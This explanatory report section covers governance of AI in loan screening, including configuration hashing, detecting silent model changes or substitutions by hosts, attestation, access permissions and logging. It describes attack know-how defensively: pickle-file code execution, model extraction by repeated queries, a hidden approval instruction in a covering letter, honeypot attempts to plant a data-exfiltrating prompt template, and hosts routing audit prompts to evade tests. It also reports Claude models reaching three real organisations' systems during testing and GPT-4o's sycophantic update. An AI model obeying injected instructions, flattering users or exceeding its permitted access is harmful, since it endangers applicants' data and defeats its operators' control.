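The hash of the trees is not enough to identify the lender's flagging system, because a separate program, the feature code, computes the trees' inputs from the raw application. Suppose an applicant earns $3,000 a month before tax and pays $1,000 a month towards debts. The feature code calculates debt payments as 33% of income. A programmer then changes it to use income after tax, which is $2,300, and the figure becomes 43%. If a tree branches at 40%, the application now takes a different branch, although the file of trees and its hash have not changed.

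The threshold is often stored in a settings file that an analyst can edit. If someone raises it from 0.15 to 0.20, every probability stays the same but the system misses more bad loans. Analysts can often also edit the rules that fill in missing values and the codes that stand for categories such as "self-employed".

The lender can deal with all of this by listing every component with its hash in a manifest, then hashing and signing the manifest, so that one string identifies the whole configuration. However, no hash can cover data that arrives from outside. If a credit bureau changes how it counts missed payments, every component will still match, but one column will have a new meaning. It also helps to keep a few hundred fixed applications with their recorded scores and run them through the live system from time to time. Boosted trees should reproduce the scores, so any difference points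 to a component that the manifest left out.

The lender should also keep the tested file, since it may not be able to recreate it. A build is reproducible if the same source always produces exactly the same output. Training often isn't reproducible, because the program samples records at random and several processors may add numbers in a different order each time. Retraining on the same loans could therefore produce slightly different trees and an entirely different hash.

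### What else to fix for an open-weight model

A self-hosted language model needs a longer manifest. Besides the weights and the lender's own prompt and filters, it should cover:

- the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and turns the output back into text;
- the prompt template, which adds the markers that separate the lender's instructions from the applicant's documents and show where the answer should begin;
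- the numerical precision of the weights and calculations;
- any adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change the model's behaviour while the original files, and their hashes, stay the same;
- the serving software, its version and its settings, including how it chooses among likely tokens;
- the type of hardware.

Even if all of these stay fixed, the lender may not get identical answers. A server handles many requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and so the rounding. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the probabilities for the first token of the reply fluctuated around an average. When the system is a language model, comparisons of its answers to the lender's fixed applications therefore need a tolerance, as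 do replays of logged decisions. Some newer serving software removes the effect of batch size.

### Files that run code

Some model files are risky to open. Python, the language most people use to build models, has a standard format for saving objects called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can call almost any function on the machine. Someone who tampers with the file can make it copy the lender's passwords as soon as a member of staff loads it, before any testing begins. People often save classical models as pickle files, so the risk isn't limited to downloaded models.

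Safer formats contain only data. Safetensors, which is common for open-weight models, stores the numbers and a description of their layout, and some boosted-tree libraries can save their trees as plain text. A few open-weight models also come with their own Python files, which the loading software will run if the user permits it. The lender should check the hash and signature before it opens any file, and load unfamiliar models on an isolated machine. A safe format protects only the machine, because a hidden trigger in the weights is stored as numbers like the rest of the model.

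### Stable references for hosted models

When the lender calls a hosted model, all it has is a name. *Referential Security* gives a definition of what such a name would need to provide. Let *i* be an identifier, such as a model name, and let *r* be the way of getting from the identifier to a configuration, such as sending a request to the host. Let *C* be a context, meaning the times, places and users for which someone wants to rely on a claim. The identifier is a stable reference if every observation *c* in that context leads to the same configuration *s*:

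r(i; c) = s for every c in C

Suppose the lender tests a hosted model in March and wants to rely on the result for all its applications until September. The model's name is a stable reference for this purpose only if every request in those six months reaches the configuration tested in March. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim "bound" when this condition holds. An unbound claim may still be true of the tested system, but nobody can tell whether that system is the one now answering requests. If another researcher fails to reproduce a result, they can't tell whether the original was wrong, their own method differed or the host changed something.

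A host can change a system in many ways while keeping the same name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, lower numerical precision, a switch to a smaller model trained to imitate the original, and new system prompts (instructions the host adds to every request). Most such changes are ordinary maintenance, and the host needn't intend to deceive anyone.

Some developers promise to keep each released version of a model unchanged. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID and that it gives an updated version a new ID. A fixed ID is more useful to the lender than a name that always points to the newest version, but a customer can't directly check that the developer has kept its promise. The promise also doesn't rule out accidents, such as the serving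 faults that degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025.

### The fingerprint study

Replies from one of OpenAI's interfaces include a short code, called the system fingerprint, which is more specific than a model name. According to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), the code identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. It changes when the customer changes the request settings or when OpenAI updates its servers, which OpenAI expected to do "a few times a year".

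Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the fingerprint works as a stable reference. From March 11 to May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 from each of six OpenAI model names. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100 requests, always from the same account. They kept the seed (the number that starts the random choice of tokens) fixed and set the temperature, which controls how random that choice is, to zero, so only the time varied on the customer's side.

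Each model name had between 37 and 223 distinct fingerprints. Four of the names included a date, which customers usually take to mean a fixed version, but even these had between 37 and 163. No fingerprint accounted for more than 19% of a name's replies. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the version dated August 2024, which fits OpenAI's statement that the undated name pointed to that version. Even so, an auditor who recorded a fingerprint in March could not have used it to recognise the same system in May. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint field, and its newer interface doesn't include it.

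The study shows that requests under one name reached many different server configurations, which is strong evidence against using the fingerprint as a reference. It is weak evidence about the models themselves, and does not show that the model behaved in 37 or 223 different ways. A fingerprint could change because a request went to another group of machines or because OpenAI updated a piece of serving software, with little or no effect on the answers. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide says only that outputs may differ when the fingerprint does. The definition of an unstable reference also requires the configurations to be "materially different", which the study did not measure.

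A model can also give different answers while its fingerprint stays the same. In the 2023 guide, OpenAI asked a model five times for a short news item about Mars, with the same seed and a temperature of zero. All five replies had the same fingerprint, but there were four different texts among them.

Someone has to measure a system's outputs to learn how it behaves. Chauvin and colleagues measured the outputs of 189 hosted models from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They sent each model the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Then they compared the average probabilities in one 24-hour window with those in the next. Because the averages normally fluctuate a little, they counted a change only when the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level.

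The researchers found 37 suspected changes, of which 34 affected open-weight models. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints they followed showed a change, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had 129 fingerprints in the later study. This makes it more plausible that the fingerprints changed while the behaviour stayed the same, but doesn't prove it, because the two studies cover different months. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. However, it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on the routing service OpenRouter returned them.

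### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model's behaviour sometimes changes a great deal while its name stays the same. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

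In less than a week, users of "GPT-4o" therefore had the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and then the old model again. A researcher who had measured GPT-4o's flattery in mid-April would have been right about only the first and last. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its automated evaluations and trials with a small number of users had looked good, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

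The episode concerned the ChatGPT app, and a lender would more likely call a dated version through OpenAI's developer interface. But the lender's staff might also use the app to summarise a difficult application, and they could not have seen from the name on the screen that anything had changed. A change to the system prompt alone can make the system in use differ from the one tested. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

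### Testing a host against the published weights

If a third company hosts an open-weight model, the lender can compare the host's answers with those from its own copy of the weights. The host has a motive to use a smaller model or lower precision, because either costs less to run and a customer cannot detect the change from any single reply.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the host and from a reference copy. For any two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same character or token. It then compares the average counts:

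difference = (average within the reference) + (average within the host) − 2 × (average between the two)

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If instead two reference answers match in 20 positions on average, two of the host's answers match in 24, and a reference answer and a host answer match in only 15, the result is 20 + 24 − (2 × 15) = 14. To judge whether a result could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often the shuffled sets give a result at least as large.

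In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, and it flagged 11. Some differed from the published weights about as much as a different model would. The test was weak at detecting a moderate reduction in numerical precision. The results are also more than two years old.

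A test can also flag an honest host that uses a different temperature, discourages repeated words or adds a system prompt, since each of these changes the text. *Model Equality Testing* allowed the host two levels of numerical precision but otherwise assumed that it used the auditor's settings. If an auditor raises the alarm threshold to allow for all the other legitimate settings, the test may no longer detect a host that uses a cheaper model for only some requests.

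### How API-TAIL works

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for that harder case. It is based on the observation that an honest host's settings shift all of its answers together, while a substitute model produces some answers that the claimed model would rarely write.

The auditor sends ordinary prompts to the host, one answer per prompt, and feeds each answer through a local copy of the claimed model. The surprisal of each token that the host returned is minus the logarithm of the probability that the local model gives it, so unlikely tokens have a high surprisal. The auditor can also calculate the average surprisal *H* and its variance *σ²* that the claimed model's own choices would have at that position. Adding over all the tokens in an answer gives its score:

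z = Σ(surprisal − H) / √(Σσ²)

Suppose the total surprisal of an answer is 39, the expected total is 24 and the variances add up to 16. The score is (39 − 24) / √16 = 3.75. A score near zero is typical of the claimed model, and 3.75 is very unusual.

All of these quantities depend on the temperature, which the auditor may not know. So the auditor tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one at which the sum of the whole batch's scores is closest to zero. This removes most of the shift caused by an honest host's settings. A few bad answers from a substitute remain visible because they have little effect on the sum of 200 scores. When the researchers instead fixed the temperature at 1, the test lost all its power in three of the four combinations of model and answer length they tried.

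Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. Even an honest host will have some, so the auditor needs a threshold. To set it, the researchers generated answers from the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulated 2,000 honest audits for each. For each configuration, they found the count that 95% of the audits did not exceed, and they used the largest of these counts as the threshold. For batches of 200 answers, the threshold was between 5 and 8.

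### How well API-TAIL works

Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 endpoints that they classed as plain and honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9%, below their 10% limit. They judged honesty from the hosts' documentation and a short check of the temperature setting, so it is partly an assumption. They also set aside 10 endpoints that used very low precision, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. On long answers, the alarm rates for these ranged from zero to 99%. A lender might want an alarm in such cases, but it would not show that the host had swapped the model.

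To measure the test's power, the researchers mixed answers from a substitute into answers from the claimed model. The table shows how often the test raised an alarm in audits of 200 requests when a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B wrote 10% of the answers. Short answers were limited to 30 tokens and generated at a fixed temperature, while long answers were limited to 400 tokens and generated with the host's default settings.

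| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from another company's servers | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Related model that uses only part of its weights for each token | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Model from a different family (DeepSeek) | 100% | 100% |

For Gemma, the test detected each substitute in at least 89% of audits. *Model Equality Testing*, adapted to the same range of legitimate settings, detected none of the main substitutes in the short-answer tests. An API-TAIL audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor, so the lender could repeat it every week.

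The zero in the table shows a serious gap in the test. When the previous release came from the developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the test's power never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers from the old model. A host could produce such a mix by leaving some of its servers on the previous release. A clean result is therefore good evidence against a crude substitution but does little to rule out a subtle one.

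The test also needs the claimed model's weights, so the lender cannot use it to check a closed model.

### Comparing hosts of a closed model

For a closed model that a cloud company resells, the lender can at least compare the reseller's model with the developer's. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) does this by asking for random choices, such as a number between 1 and 100. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ from model to model. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner collected answers to ten such tasks in four languages from 165 models and measured how much the models' answer patterns differed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

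Using all 40 combinations of task and language, the method could be set to wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accept 7.3% of others. The genuine cases came from two halves of the same set of answers, which makes the task easier than in practice. When the reference came from a different host, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.88. Of 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to serve the same model, 10 gave answers that differed more than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Such a result would give the lender reason to question the reseller, but it would not prove a swap, since lower precision or an update could also cause it.

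The method needs a reference that the lender trusts, and for a closed model this is normally the developer. If the developer changes the model, the lender can only compare today's answers with answers it collected earlier. Bruckner also had to leave out models that always reason before they answer.

All of these tests become less reliable if the host tries to defeat them. A host that recognises the test prompts could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that auditors keep some prompts private and change them regularly. If the private prompts show a change and the public ones don't, the host may have adapted to the test. Even so, no set of prompts can prove a model's identity if the host has prepared for them.

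### Attestation

A host that wants to prove what it is running can also take the simple step of sharing its random seed. *DiFR* (2025) points out that different processes can produce answers that look statistically alike, but that once the seed is known, the choice of tokens is almost fully determined. An auditor with the weights can then check the host's answers nearly token by token. This doesn't help with a closed model, because the auditor has no weights to run.

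Attestation works for closed models too. The host runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the machine's owner. When the program starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software, and the software can compute hashes of the weights and settings. The hardware signs these hashes with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The program signs each answer with a second key, which the hardware has tied to the signed hashes. If an auditor has recorded the hashes of the configuration it tested, the lender can check that each answer came from that configuration without seeing the weights.

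The lender still has to trust several parties. The manufacturer must have designed the chip well and protected its keys, which is difficult when the host has physical possession of the machine. An independent reviewer must have read the software, because a program could report the hash of one model and send requests to another. Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation gives no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. As with OpenAI's fingerprints, every routine update to the serving software changes the hashes, so someone has to decide which new configurations an old test result still covers.

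Ristea and Mavroudis list the main costs as suitable hardware, engineering work and a system for managing keys, which they say does not yet exist for AI. Parts of such a system do exist. Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported trusted execution since the H100 generation, and since 2024 Apple has run some of its AI features on servers that must attest to running software listed in a public log before an iPhone sends them data. But Apple controls the phones, the servers and the software, whereas a lender that buys access to a frontier model can get attestation only if the developer chooses to offer it, and would have to ask for it in the contract.

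### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender rely on cryptography instead of trusting hardware. The host first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. With each answer, it computes a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the lender's input. The lender can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. A host that used other weights could not produce a valid proof unless it broke the cryptography. The proof covers only the calculation that the host agreed to prove, so it would not reveal an extra filter or a hidden instruction outside that calculation. Someone also has to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model that the auditor tested.

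The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. By 2024, according to Chauvin and colleagues, a system called zkLLM could produce a proof in several minutes for a language model with 13 billion weights. At ten minutes per proof, 1,000 applications would take about a week of continuous computing, and frontier models are far larger than the one zkLLM handled.

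The computation needed for a proof depends on the size of the calculation being proved, so proofs suit small models much better than large ones. A logistic regression needs only a few dozen multiplications and additions, and boosted trees need mostly comparisons. The vendor that sells the lender a credit score could therefore prove that each score came from the model the auditor examined, without revealing the model's coefficients.

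## Who can query, change or copy the model?

As well as identifying the configuration in use, the lender has to control who can query, change or copy it. Permission to query a model lets someone send it inputs and receive outputs. Permission to change it covers everything in the configuration, including the weights, the prompt and the threshold. Permission to copy it lets someone take a copy of the weights elsewhere. A loan officer needs to query the flagging system every day but has no reason to change or copy it, so the lender should grant these permissions separately.

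| System | Who controls queries | Who controls changes | Who controls copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Lender | Lender | Lender, though users may be able to reconstruct the model from its outputs |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Lender | Lender, for its own copy | Nobody, for the released weights. Lender, for its own adapters and prompts |
| Hosted frontier model | Provider, for the lender's account. Lender, for its own staff and software | Provider, except for the lender's prompts and settings | Provider |

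### Separation of duties for a classical model

The lender's boosted trees are stored in a file small enough to email, and ordinary file permissions can protect them. The main danger is that one person holds every permission. An analyst who is keen to see a new model in use could train it, approve the test results and put it on the live server without anyone else checking it.

Separation of duties means dividing these steps between people. The analyst trains the trees and uploads them to the model registry, but cannot mark them as approved. A member of the risk team who did not help build the model reviews the test results and approves one exact version. A release program then copies that version to the live server. The program can read approved files but cannot approve anything, and staff normally cannot write to the live server. The same rules should apply to the feature code and the threshold,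 since changing either can let more bad loans through.

At a small lender with only two analysts, one can train the model and the other can approve it. This fails if people share passwords, or if an administrator can grant themselves any permission without a colleague noticing. An auditor can compare the names of the trainer and the approver for every release in the past year. The auditor can also ask an analyst to try to approve their own model on a test copy of the registry. If the registry blocks the attempt, that is better evidence that the roles are separate than a written policy.

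### What repeated queries reveal

Someone who can only query a model may still be able to copy it. Take a logistic regression with *d* inputs, which returns a probability *p*:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The attacker knows the inputs and the probability but not the constant *b* or the *d* weights. Each query gives one linear equation, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all of them, or 21 queries for a model with 20 inputs. Suppose an attacker raises only the applicant's debt payments, from 30% to 40% of income, and the probability rises from 10% to 15%. The left-hand side goes from −2.197 to −1.735, so ten percentage points of debt payments add about 0.46 to it.

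Boosted trees take more queries, because the attacker must find where the trees branch. Hiding the probability also slows the attack, but a yes-or-no answer still reveals information. Suppose a broker can submit invented applications, and the flag disappears once income passes some level between $0 and $100,000. The broker can find that level to the nearest dollar in 17 queries by halving the range each time, and will then know what income to claim. An attacker with a full copy can search for such weaknesses without sending the lender any more queries. OWASP's *General controls*, part of a guide to AI security, lists model parameters among the assets to protect, partly because attackers can use them to prepare harmful inputs.

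Queries can also reveal training data. A model is often more confident about records it was trained on, so someone who already has a person's details may be able to tell whether that person was in the training set. This works poorly if the model has not memorised its records. Language models can also repeat passages from their training data word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of memorised passages, some containing people's names and phone numbers, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. If the lender trains an open-weight model further on its loan files, only people allowed to read those files should be able to query it.

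A rate limit caps how many queries an account can make in a given time. It does little against the 21-query attack, because almost any limit that allows normal work would allow 21 queries. Rounding the probabilities or returning only the flag helps more. Rate limits are more useful against someone collecting a language model's answers to train an imitation of it. At 100 queries a day, one account would need 27 years to collect a million answers, but attackers can open more accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Providers therefore also need to look for accounts that act together.

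### Protecting a self-hosted model

A self-hosted language model runs on an inference server, a program that loads the weights and answers requests over a network. The lender has to decide which people and programs can reach it, and some popular servers provide little protection by themselves. By default, Ollama, for example, does not authenticate callers and accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

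Other servers offer an API key, a secret string that callers must include with each request, but the key may not protect every function. The documentation for vLLM, another widely used server, warns that its key covers only addresses that begin with certain prefixes and leaves many other sensitive functions on the same server open. It advises operators to block all incoming connections except those to the port that answers requests, and to let only trusted machines reach the ports used for internal communication.

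*Security Considerations*, the guidance for Intel's OpenVINO server, recommends putting the model behind a reverse proxy, a separate program that receives every request first, encrypts the traffic and checks whether the caller is authorised. The lender could set the proxy to accept requests only from its loan software, and only for generating text. Requests to load, replace or delete a model would then never reach the inference server. The lender should also block outgoing connections from the server, so that an intruder could not easily send the weights elsewhere or fetch a different model.

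Permission to change the model has to cover adapters as well as the original weights. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) points out that an adapter typically holds only 1–2% as many weights as the model, and that staff can swap one in while the system is running. People share adapters through public websites, code repositories and storage services, often without the checks they would apply to other software. Red Hat sells a product meant to reduce this risk. The lender should treat a new adapter or a change to the prompt as a new release, with tests and a second person's approval.

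### Servers left open to the internet

Many operators have not taken these precautions. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 different Ollama hosts on the public internet over 293 days. Most were there only briefly. About 23,000 hosts generated most of the activity, and 36% of all hosts appeared only once. A count at a single moment is therefore much lower. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a search engine for internet-connected devices that listed nearly 20,000 open Ollama servers.

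A reachable server may not answer queries. In an earlier scan, Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 10,600 public Ollama hosts and sent each one two harmless questions. About 1,500 answered at least one. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found access more open in a smaller sample, where 57% of requests for generated text and 75% of requests for a list of models succeeded without authentication. The studies used different samples and requests, so their results do not show whether security improved or worsened.

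Elzer and colleagues built a honeypot, a decoy that records everyone who contacts it, to see what strangers do with such servers. It imitated Ollama but had no model behind it. They ran four copies, two in a commercial data centre and two on a university network, from June 29 to September 20, 2026. The copies received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. In about 79% of the requests, the sender only checked which software or models were present, and some of these senders may have been legitimate researchers.

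Elzer and colleagues also recorded 3,983 attempts to add, create, upload or delete models. Most were requests to download a model onto the server, and these came from only 45 addresses. Many used invented model names, apparently to test whether the server would accept the request. Other attempts were more clearly hostile. In 29 cases, someone tried to create a model under the name of an existing official one, which could have led users to trust an altered version. One attacker tried to add an instruction to the prompt template that would make the model send user data to an outside address. Others tried to read password files or install software that mines cryptocurrency. The honeypot had no real model, so the study can't show how often these attempts would have succeeded.

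An open server can therefore let strangers query the model using the lender's computing power, change the model that handles the lender's applications and possibly copy the lender's own modified weights through the upload function.

### Why a developer cannot withdraw released weights

The developer of an open-weight model has little control over who queries, changes or copies it. Anyone who downloads the weights has a complete copy that works without contacting the developer. The developer can delete the files from its page, publish a corrected version or change the licence for future releases, but none of this removes existing copies. A licence can forbid harmful uses, and the developer might sue someone who breaks it. But it would first have to find out who that person is and what they are doing, and it receives no information from the downloaded copy.

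SentinelLABS contrasts this with hosted services, where the provider can monitor use, detect abuse and close accounts. At least 201 of the open servers it scanned used standard prompts designed to remove a model's safety restrictions. SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network for 19% of its observations, which makes it harder to find someone responsible. But the lack of central control also benefits the lender, because no developer can cut off a model that runs on the lender's own servers.

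### Keys, identity checks and suspension for hosted models

The provider of a hosted model gives the lender an account and one or more API keys. Anyone who obtains a key can use the model at the lender's expense, so the lender should store keys in a protected system and replace them regularly. OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers divide an account into projects or workspaces with separate keys and spending limits. The lender could have one for testing and another for live applications, give its developers only the test key, and let only a few administrators create new keys. A key identifies an account or a program rather than an individual loan officer, so the lender's own software has to check which employee is making a request and whether that employee may see the loan application.

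Providers also use identity to decide who gets which capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its models and features through the developer interface. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security professionals fuller access to its models' cybersecurity abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and limited it to selected organisations. Tiered access is useful because the same request, such as finding a flaw in a program, can come from someone who wants to fix it or someone who wants to exploit it.

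An identity check cannot establish what a person intends, and a criminal can steal a verified account. Tiers also complicate testing. If a provider applies different filters to different accounts, a specialist's results from privileged access may not apply to the system that the lender gets. The lender should therefore test from the kind of account it will use in production.

A provider that detects abuse can suspend the account. In November 2025, CBS News reported, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese hackers had used Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies, and that a small number of the attacks succeeded. *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers*, published by 1001rss, quotes the company as saying that it investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. The bans stopped the hackers from using those accounts, but only after some attacks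 had succeeded. A provider can also suspend a customer by mistake, so the lender needs a fallback, such as sending every application to a person or switching back to its boosted trees.

A provider has to examine customers' requests to detect abuse, and the lender's requests contain payslips and bank statements. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict which employees can read business customers' data, with exceptions for purposes such as investigating abuse. Anthropic has also introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026), this system combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep customers' requests and replies. This should reduce the need for staff to read customers' data. But the lender cannot see Anthropic's internal permissions,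 so it has to rely on the contract and any independent audit of these controls.

### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

If a hosted model's provider has a security failure, an intruder could read applicants' documents, alter the model or steal its weights, however well the lender manages its keys. In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours, while testing under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for tasks such as sales and human resources.

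According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *Washington Post*'s, adds that these systems held some customers' and partners' contact details and basic user account records. Anthropic said that the researchers did not reach customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, its AI source code or the model weights.

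The two companies agree that the intrusion happened but disagree about its importance and about Cathedral's conduct. Cathedral argued that weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger the most advanced AI companies. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. This does not necessarily contradict the 12-hour figure, which may cover only the successful route.

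Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. The company found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the draft report for the *Washington Post*, thought Cathedral had found significant problems. He said every company struggles with outside software connected to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

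These accounts give a lender that uses Claude no reason to think that anyone read its applicants' documents or changed the model. But the assurance that nobody did comes from Anthropic, and neither company has named the vendors whose software was at fault. Stolen contact details could also help a criminal write a convincing email asking the lender's staff for an API key. The lender should ask how the provider separates its business systems from the machines that run the model, whether audits cover outside software, and how soon it would tell customers about an intrusion. A lender that runs its own model has to answer the same questions about itself, and it may have a much smaller security team than the provider.

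### Permissions for a model with tools

Permissions become more important when a language model can act. Suppose the lender lets its model open application files to compare payslips with bank statements. The model writes a request in a set format that names a tool and a file, and the lender's software reads the request and opens the file. What the model can do therefore depends on which requests the software will carry out and on the permissions of the software's account.

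The principle of least privilege is to grant only the permissions a task needs. The lender could give the software an account that can read one application's files during the review and can write a flag with a note for the reviewer. The account would have no permission to approve loans, change bank details or contact anyone outside the company. Loan officers would approve loans from their own accounts.

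Suppose a covering letter contains a hidden instruction to approve the loan. The model may follow it and request an approval, but the loan system will reject the request because the account lacks permission. The prompt might also include an instruction never to approve loans. That would make the request less likely but could not rule it out, whereas the loan system will reject the request whatever the model writes.

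In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Capacity's *How Anthropic AI was able to hack three companies* quotes the company's explanation that the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the internet available. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic found the three incidents in a review of more than 141,000 test runs. The incidents were therefore rare, but a working network block would have prevented them whatever the models had been told.

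Read-only access also carries risks. If the account can open every applicant's file, hidden text in one letter could make the model copy another applicant's income into its note. If the model can also send email or browse the web, it could pass the information to an outsider. The lender should therefore assess the tools together.

It also has to look at what happens after the model answers. If the lender automatically pays out every loan that the model does not flag, a "pass" amounts to an approval, even though the model has no permission to approve anything. The hidden text would then only have to stop the model from flagging the application. To prevent this, the lender could require a person to approve every loan, or let the model add flags but not remove those raised by the boosted trees or fixed rules.

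The software that connects models to tools can also have flaws. Many products use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking AI assistants to other systems. In *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, Matthews (2026) reports that researchers at Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built around the protocol. Suppliers had fixed five that the researchers had made public, but many that the researchers had disclosed privately still had no fix in late November. The lender should therefore enforce its limits in the loan system as well as in the connecting software. Before launch, a tester can use the model's account to try to approve an invented loan, open an unrelated file and reach an outside website. All three attempts should fail, and the tester should repeat them whenever the lender adds a tool.

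## What should be logged, and who holds the records?

A log is a record that lets someone establish later what a system did and why. Suppose the lender's system does not flag a loan application on March 3, 2026, and a loan officer pays out the money. The borrower stops paying in October and is 90 days behind by January. An investigator then wants to know what input the system received, which version was running, what it output and who approved the loan. If nobody recorded this information in March, the investigator usually can't recover it.

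### One record for each design

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, lists the usual parts of a log entry: the time, the component or person the entry came from, a code for the type of event, the data and a severity rating. The table applies this list to the March application, with one column for each of the lender's three designs.

| Field | Boosted trees | Self-hosted language model | Hosted frontier model |
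|---|---|---|---|
| Time and case | March 3, 2026, 10:14:07 UTC, application 20417 | Same | Same, plus the host's request number |
| Version | Hash of the manifest for the trees, feature code and threshold | Hash of the manifest for the weights, adapters, prompt template, serving software and hardware | Model name requested, model name returned, hash of the lender's own prompt |
| Input | Income $3,000 a month, debt payments $1,000, computed ratio 33%, no missed payments, and so on for every column | Full prompt, including the text of the payslips, bank statements and covering letter, and two passages from the lender's policy manual | Same text, as the lender sent it |
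| Settings | Threshold 0.15 | Temperature 0, seed 7, limit of 500 tokens | Temperature 0 if the host allows it, limit of 500 tokens |
| Tool calls | None | Request to open credit file 20417, and the text that came back | Same |
| Output | Score 0.12 | Full reasoning and answer, ending in "pass" | Full answer, ending in "pass", with a summary of the reasoning |
| Result | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Human action | Officer 12 approved the loan at 15:40 | Same | Same |

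The record for the trees includes both the raw income and the ratio, so that a change in the feature code that computes one from the other can be detected. It must also include the threshold, because otherwise an investigator who finds a score of 0.17 and no flag can't tell whether the software failed or someone had raised the threshold to 0.20.

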